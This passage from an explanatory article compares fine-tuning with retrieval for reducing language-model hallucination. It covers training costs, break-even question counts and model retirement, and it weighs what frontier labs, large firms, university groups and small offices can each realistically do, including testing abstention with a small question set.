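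The calculation also depends on the trained model working without the documents, which it often can't do. Models usually answer questions about new facts more accurately when retrieval supplies those facts. A doctor or lawyer may also need to see the source, and a trained model can't reliably identify where it learned something. A law office may have to keep one client's files from staff who work for another client. It can restrict who may search each file, but once a model is trained on the files, anyone who uses it could get answers drawn from them. If training only reduced the documents from 3,000 tokens per question to 1,000, the $50,000 run would pay for itself only after 12.5 million questions.

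For these reasons, many businesses train models to use retrieval better rather than to replace it. Exa, a search company, used Tinker to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to search the web. Exa reports that the model's accuracy on questions that require several facts rose from 50.0% to 83.9%, compared with 77.4% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that used the same search tools without this training.

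Training also has to pay for itself before the model becomes outdated. LoRA's matrices fit one model's weights, and a new model usually has different weights and often a different shape. The new model will also know different things, so the developer has to redo any abstention examples. An organisation that repeats the $50,000 run every year needs 8.3 million questions a year to break even, or nearly 23,000 a day.

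Hosted services may force customers to change models by retiring the ones they trained. Thinking Machines Lab retired 19 models from Tinker on June 12, 2026, including six versions of Llama. Customers who had downloaded their trained weights could still run them elsewhere on the open base model. OpenAI's customers can't run their trained models elsewhere, although OpenAI says it may sometimes provide dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A retrieval system is easier to move to a new model, since the documents and search index can stay as they are while the organisation tests it.

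### What each kind of organisation can do

A frontier laboratory can use every method described so far. It can change the pre-training data, reward abstention, pay experts and test the model after each stage to see what helped. This work requires specialists in data, evaluation and large computer systems. For example, *HybridFlow* notes that training a 70-billion-parameter model with RLHF can require moving 140 GB of weights between GPUs in every round. The laboratory also decides how readily its model abstains, and everyone who builds on the model starts with that behaviour.

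Large firms rarely need to pre-train a model, but they can afford the data and staff to adapt one. The investment firm Bridgewater used Tinker to train Qwen3-235B to pick out relevant financial news and other useful information. It reports 84.7% accuracy on six such tasks, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, at about a fourteenth of the running cost. These tasks suit fine-tuning because they have checkable answers and lie close to the training data. The results don't show that the model would invent less when writing a report. To find that out, the firm would need its own test of abstention, engineers to run the training and experts to judge the answers. The choice of base model also matters, because the adapted model inherits its gaps in knowledge, which the firm's own data may not fill.

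A university group can do much of the research on hallucination with modest equipment. Wang and colleagues used four GPUs with 48 GB each, and say that one would have been enough for all their training, given more time. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce Thinking Machines Lab's findings with free tools. Hosted training services are another option. MIT researchers used one, Tinker, while developing a form of self-distillation that raised a Qwen model's accuracy at using software tools to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model's average score on earlier abilities barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 56.0%.

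Reliable evidence about reinforcement learning is harder for such a group to obtain. Repeating one of *LazyMem*'s eight-day runs with ten random seeds would take 80 days on the same machine. The group can compare a model before and after each training stage it runs itself, but it can't tell which of the developer's earlier stages made the model prone to guess unless the developer released the intermediate versions.

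A small hospital or law office can easily afford the $13 training bill, but it may have nobody who can prepare the data, recognise a failed run or notice that the model has stopped abstaining. O'Neill and colleagues make the first attempt easier by recommending settings that worked across models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters: a LoRA rank of 64, a learning rate of 0.001 and about two passes through the data. But at three times that learning rate, some of their runs left the model worse than before training. Using a hosted service also means sending confidential records to an outside company. Training on a single 48 GB card in the office would avoid this, but somebody would have to maintain the hardware.

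Organizations can also buy from a specialist. Lightning Rod Labs trained GPT-OSS-120B to predict from patients' notes whether they would later need treatments such as dialysis. The model's calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.040 on 500 questions about past cases, though Thinking Machines Lab cautions that this result doesn't establish how the model would perform in a clinic.

Most small offices will do better with an existing model and retrieval. The provider then decides when the model should answer and when it should abstain, and the office can adjust this only through prompts and settings. Offices can still test models to choose between providers. A pharmacist or lawyer could write 200 questions from everyday work, including some that have no answer, and run them again whenever the provider changes the model. If a model's true error rate is 5%, the rate measured on 200 questions will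 usually fall between 2% and 8%. That is precise enough to reject a model that invents an answer to one question in five.
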